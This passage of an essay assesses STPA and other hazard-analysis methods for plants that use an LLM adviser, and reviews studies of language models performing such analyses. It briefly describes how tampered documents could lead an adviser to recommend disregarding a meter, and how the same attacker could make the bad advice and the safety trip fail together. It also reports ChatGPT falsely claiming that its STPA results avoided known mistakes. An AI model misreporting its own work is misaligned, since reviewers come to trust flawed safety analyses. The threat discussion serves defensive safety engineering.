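Thomas and Young add that without the standard, people might have blamed the poor progress on STPA itself. They are probably right about this project, because skipping most of the work would ruin the results of any method. But Thomas co-developed STPA, and Young created STPA-Sec. If every poor result is blamed on poor execution, no result can count against the method. A plant can guard against this by deciding in advance what a good analysis should find. For example, it could withhold the reports of three past near misses from the analysts,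 then check whether their scenarios cover those events.

### Whether STPA finds more causes

In the fertiliser plant study that Leveson considers the best comparison with HAZOP, a fire had already shown what the HAZOP missed. Most other comparisons lack this outside check, so they can only show how one list of causes differs from another.

In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2025), Koivisto, a consultant at Jensen Hughes, compared STPA with the existing risk model for a spent fuel pool's backup cooling at Loviisa, a working nuclear plant in Finland. The model contained 40 failure modes for 27 components, taken from an FMEA, and four operator errors. STPA found all of them and described the operator errors in more detail. The model had a single probability for an operator not recognising the need for the system or failing to operate it, while STPA separated causes such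 as incorrect instructions and a mistaken understanding of the situation.

Koivisto still concluded that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the added time. The warning is fair, but people operate the valves and pump in that system by hand, and STPA should help most where software makes decisions. His paper also shows why a second reader is useful. One of its three sample unsafe control actions is that the field operator "does fully open the valves", apparently with the word "not" missing. Inverting the entry as printed would give a constraint that stops the operator from turning on the water.

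FMEA and STPA performed about equally well on a system with much more software. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied an FMEA to a car system that warns of collisions and brakes if the driver doesn't respond, then compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. Their FMEA covered software defects, interface errors and security as well as broken parts, which may explain much of the similarity. Sulaman had led the earlier STPA, so the two analyses weren't independent.

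Other results favour STPA. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, used it to find real flaws in control-system designs that teams using traditional methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, wrote that in some systems STPA had found faults that the traditional methods ignored. These results show that STPA can find new problems, but a second analysis with any method might do that too.

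None of these comparisons measures completeness, because nobody has the full list of causes. Two teams that work separately can at least estimate its length, with a formula that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds *a* scenarios, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are missing. The formula is valid only if all scenarios are equally easy to find and the teams don't influence each other, and both conditions are doubtful. The teams must also agree on what counts as one scenario, and Koivisto notes that the number depends greatly on how far the analyst merges similar causes.

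### Labour, judgement and numerical targets

The most common practical objection to STPA is that it takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, the meetings to discuss them would alone take 80 hours.

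Thomas and Young reply with the example of the US Air Force, which trained a team and applied STPA in about one to two weeks before flight tests of an AI-flown aircraft. The fertiliser plant's STPA was also quicker than its HAZOP. However, Koivisto found that even his fairly simple system produced a large number of scenarios, and that a spreadsheet was a cumbersome way to keep track of the links whenever the control structure changed. STPA also doesn't rank the scenarios, which is a problem for an existing plant that can't afford to fix everything.

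A second objection is that STPA's results depend on the analyst. Its defenders can fairly answer that the results of HAZOP and FMEA do too, and that context tables, a good facilitator and a second team all reduce the dependence. These measures help less when nobody thinks of a variable, as nearly happened with the reactor's operating mode.

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, which is harder to defend when a plant must meet a numerical target. Finland's nuclear regulator, for example, requires a probabilistic risk assessment of every power reactor. The assessment includes fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the probabilities of basic events, such as a stuck valve, into the probability that a whole system fails. Koivisto writes that fitting STPA's scenarios into this framework needs more research.

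The constructed reactor shows what the plant needs. Suppose that its owner accepts one burst vessel in 10,000 years on average, and that the vessel bursts whenever the automatic trip fails on demand. With the earlier invented figures, the cooling fails twice a year and operators alone mishandle 10% of the failures, so the reactor needs the trip 0.2 times a year. The trip may fail at most

0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

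of the time, or once in 2,000 demands. Now add an adviser that never helps but wrongly recommends "continue" in 10% of the failures, with operators following that advice half the time. The mishandled share rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The reactor then needs the trip 0.28 times a year, and the trip may fail only once in 2,800 demands.

STPA supplied none of those figures, but it did show that the calculation should include bad advice. It can also show where the calculation's assumptions fail. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the trip fails independently of the advice. An intruder who can reach both the adviser's documents and the safety controllers, as the attackers at Petro Rabigh reached the controllers there, could make the advice and the trip fail together. No plant has good data on how often such joint failures happen.

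A defender of STPA could argue that invented probabilities for software, operators and attackers are worse than none. That is a good reason to distrust a total risk figure based on them, but a plant may still be legally required to provide one. The usual compromise is to combine STPA with probabilistic assessment. NEI 20-07, a guideline from the US industry body NEI, uses STPA and insights from probabilistic assessment to control systematic failures in important nuclear control systems, and J3307 has an appendix on risk estimation.

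Koivisto also mentions a cruder option, the risk priority number, which is the product of scores for severity, frequency and ease of detection. It can sort a long list of scenarios, but a catastrophic, very rare one (5 × 1) scores the same as a trivial, very frequent one (1 × 5) if both are equally easy to detect. A plant shouldn't present such a score to a regulator as a probability.

### Language models as hazard analysts

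Many people hope that language models can do some of the hazard analysis. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for the unsafe control actions of a car's emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. When asked only once, ChatGPT missed some that human experts had already published. When experts examined each answer and asked further questions, ChatGPT found all the published ones and more. But the published lists weren't a high standard. One entry for the brake gives no context for its claim that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard.

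The next year, in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asked it for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first hazards it listed were component failures, such as a thermal control malfunction, which is the same mistake as listing hallucination as a hazard for the reactor. After two hours and 22 prompts, Thomas had two acceptable hazards. He estimates that a person new to STPA needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part and 10 to 20 minutes to do it.

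Thomas used plain prompts, and models have improved a lot since, so the timings are mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT correctly recited the handbook's list of common mistakes but then wrongly stated that its results avoided them. Thomas expected that a reviewer who receives many plausible results would start to look only for obvious errors. That concern still applies, and operators can come to rely on an adviser in much the same way.

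Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better figures. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

The 98% score for scenarios looks less impressive given what the judges accepted. The prompt also contained hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the scenarios concerned these. The judges accepted all 22 as correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with wheel brakes and explains no more than "model error" does. The test material came from the *STPA Handbook*, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. Nobody counted the scenarios that GPT-4o left out.

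Results for HAZOP without human help are worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37% of the models' scenarios were semantically valid, and the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. On the reactor, a model with that bias would suggest reminding operators to check the flow where a gate or an automatic trip would protect better.

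Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues gave a model more guidance in *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), which they presented at a safety symposium in 2026. They used worked examples and several stages of prompts to apply the model to a portable water production system, and experts on the system reviewed the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the output. The researchers aimed to support the early stages of a HAZOP, and they too advise caution in parts of the work. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, warns that the answer to a single request for hazards is hard to trace and review, so engineers using its own tool check the work at set points.

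Drafting the documents is easier. In NRIC's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), experts judged an AI-generated chapter of a nuclear safety document to be an acceptable first draft. NRIC expects such drafts to halve the writing effort.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a way to stop a model from skipping parts of an STPA. The model first proposes the controllers and their control actions. Ordinary software then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. Further checks flag vague words such as "timely".

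This ensures that the model considers all four types of unsafe control action, but only for the controllers it has put in the diagram. If it leaves out the reactor's maintainers, there will be no slot for them. Across three test systems, the tool produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list could be more thorough or just more repetitive, and the plant's staff can't determine which from the count.

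The tool also analysed itself. The prompt contained the eight rules that govern the tool's records and checks, so the models didn't discover them independently. Two Claude models together reproduced all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced three. The paper concludes that the model's ability is the limiting factor, but the GPT pair did better without any rules in the prompt, averaging 4.7 rules over three runs.

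### When similar models advise and analyse

The choice of model also matters if the plant's adviser and the analysis tool run on the same model or similar ones, because both may make the same mistake. Suppose the model tends to overlook the difference between a 90 °C alarm during start-up and one during normal running. The adviser then recommends "continue" at the wrong time, and the draft analysis leaves the operating mode out of the contexts, so nobody asks how the adviser knows the mode. If the engineers also use the model to write the test alarms, those will omit the mode too, and the adviser will pass.

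Nobody seems to have measured how often such shared blind spots occur. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* recommends comparing the results of several models, but this helps only if they miss different things. Imagine a system with 100 scenarios, half obvious and half subtle. Two models each find 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, with no other connection between their results. Each finds 50, and about 41 appear on both lists. The ecologists' formula then gives

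50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61.

Together the models have found 59, so the engineers would conclude that about two are missing. In fact, 41 are missing, nearly all of them subtle.

The analysis tool can also process the same bad documents as the adviser. If its input includes the old maintenance note, it may treat the flow meter as broken and fail to flag advice to disregard the meter as dangerous. An attacker could exploit this, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a tampered system description as a hazard.

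People at the plant should therefore write the losses, hazards and control structure before they see a model's version, then use the model to look for additions. They can also test the model by removing something important from the description, such as the operating mode, and checking whether the output mentions the omission. For the analysis, a model from a different maker is probably better than the one the adviser uses. But the two are trained on much of the same public text, so an operator who has worked through several plant start-ups would be a more independent check.

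### Published analyses so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full STPA or STPA-Sec analysis of an LLM adviser in a working plant. The nearest works each lack part of it:

- Koivisto analysed a system in a working nuclear plant, but it contained no AI.
- Schulker's proposal covers an LLM that answers questions, but no physical process.
- PHASE and SAMD extend STPA and STPA-Sec to medical AI, including systems that recommend a treatment, but not to LLM advisers in plants.
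- The US Air Force's analysis covered AI in control of a real aircraft, where the AI flew instead of advising a pilot.
- *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses language models to support STPA of software built on machine learning. One of its examples is an output check that suppresses correct answers, which the reactor's gate could also do. Its example of a hazard, however, is that the software produces faulty information, so the reactor itself would be outside the analysis.

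Plants or vendors may have done such analyses privately. A complete STPA-Sec analysis describes how to cause a runaway, so a plant has good reason not to publish one. It could still publish a general version of the control structure, the hours the work took, and the number of design changes that followed, which would help other plants decide whether the labour is worthwhile.
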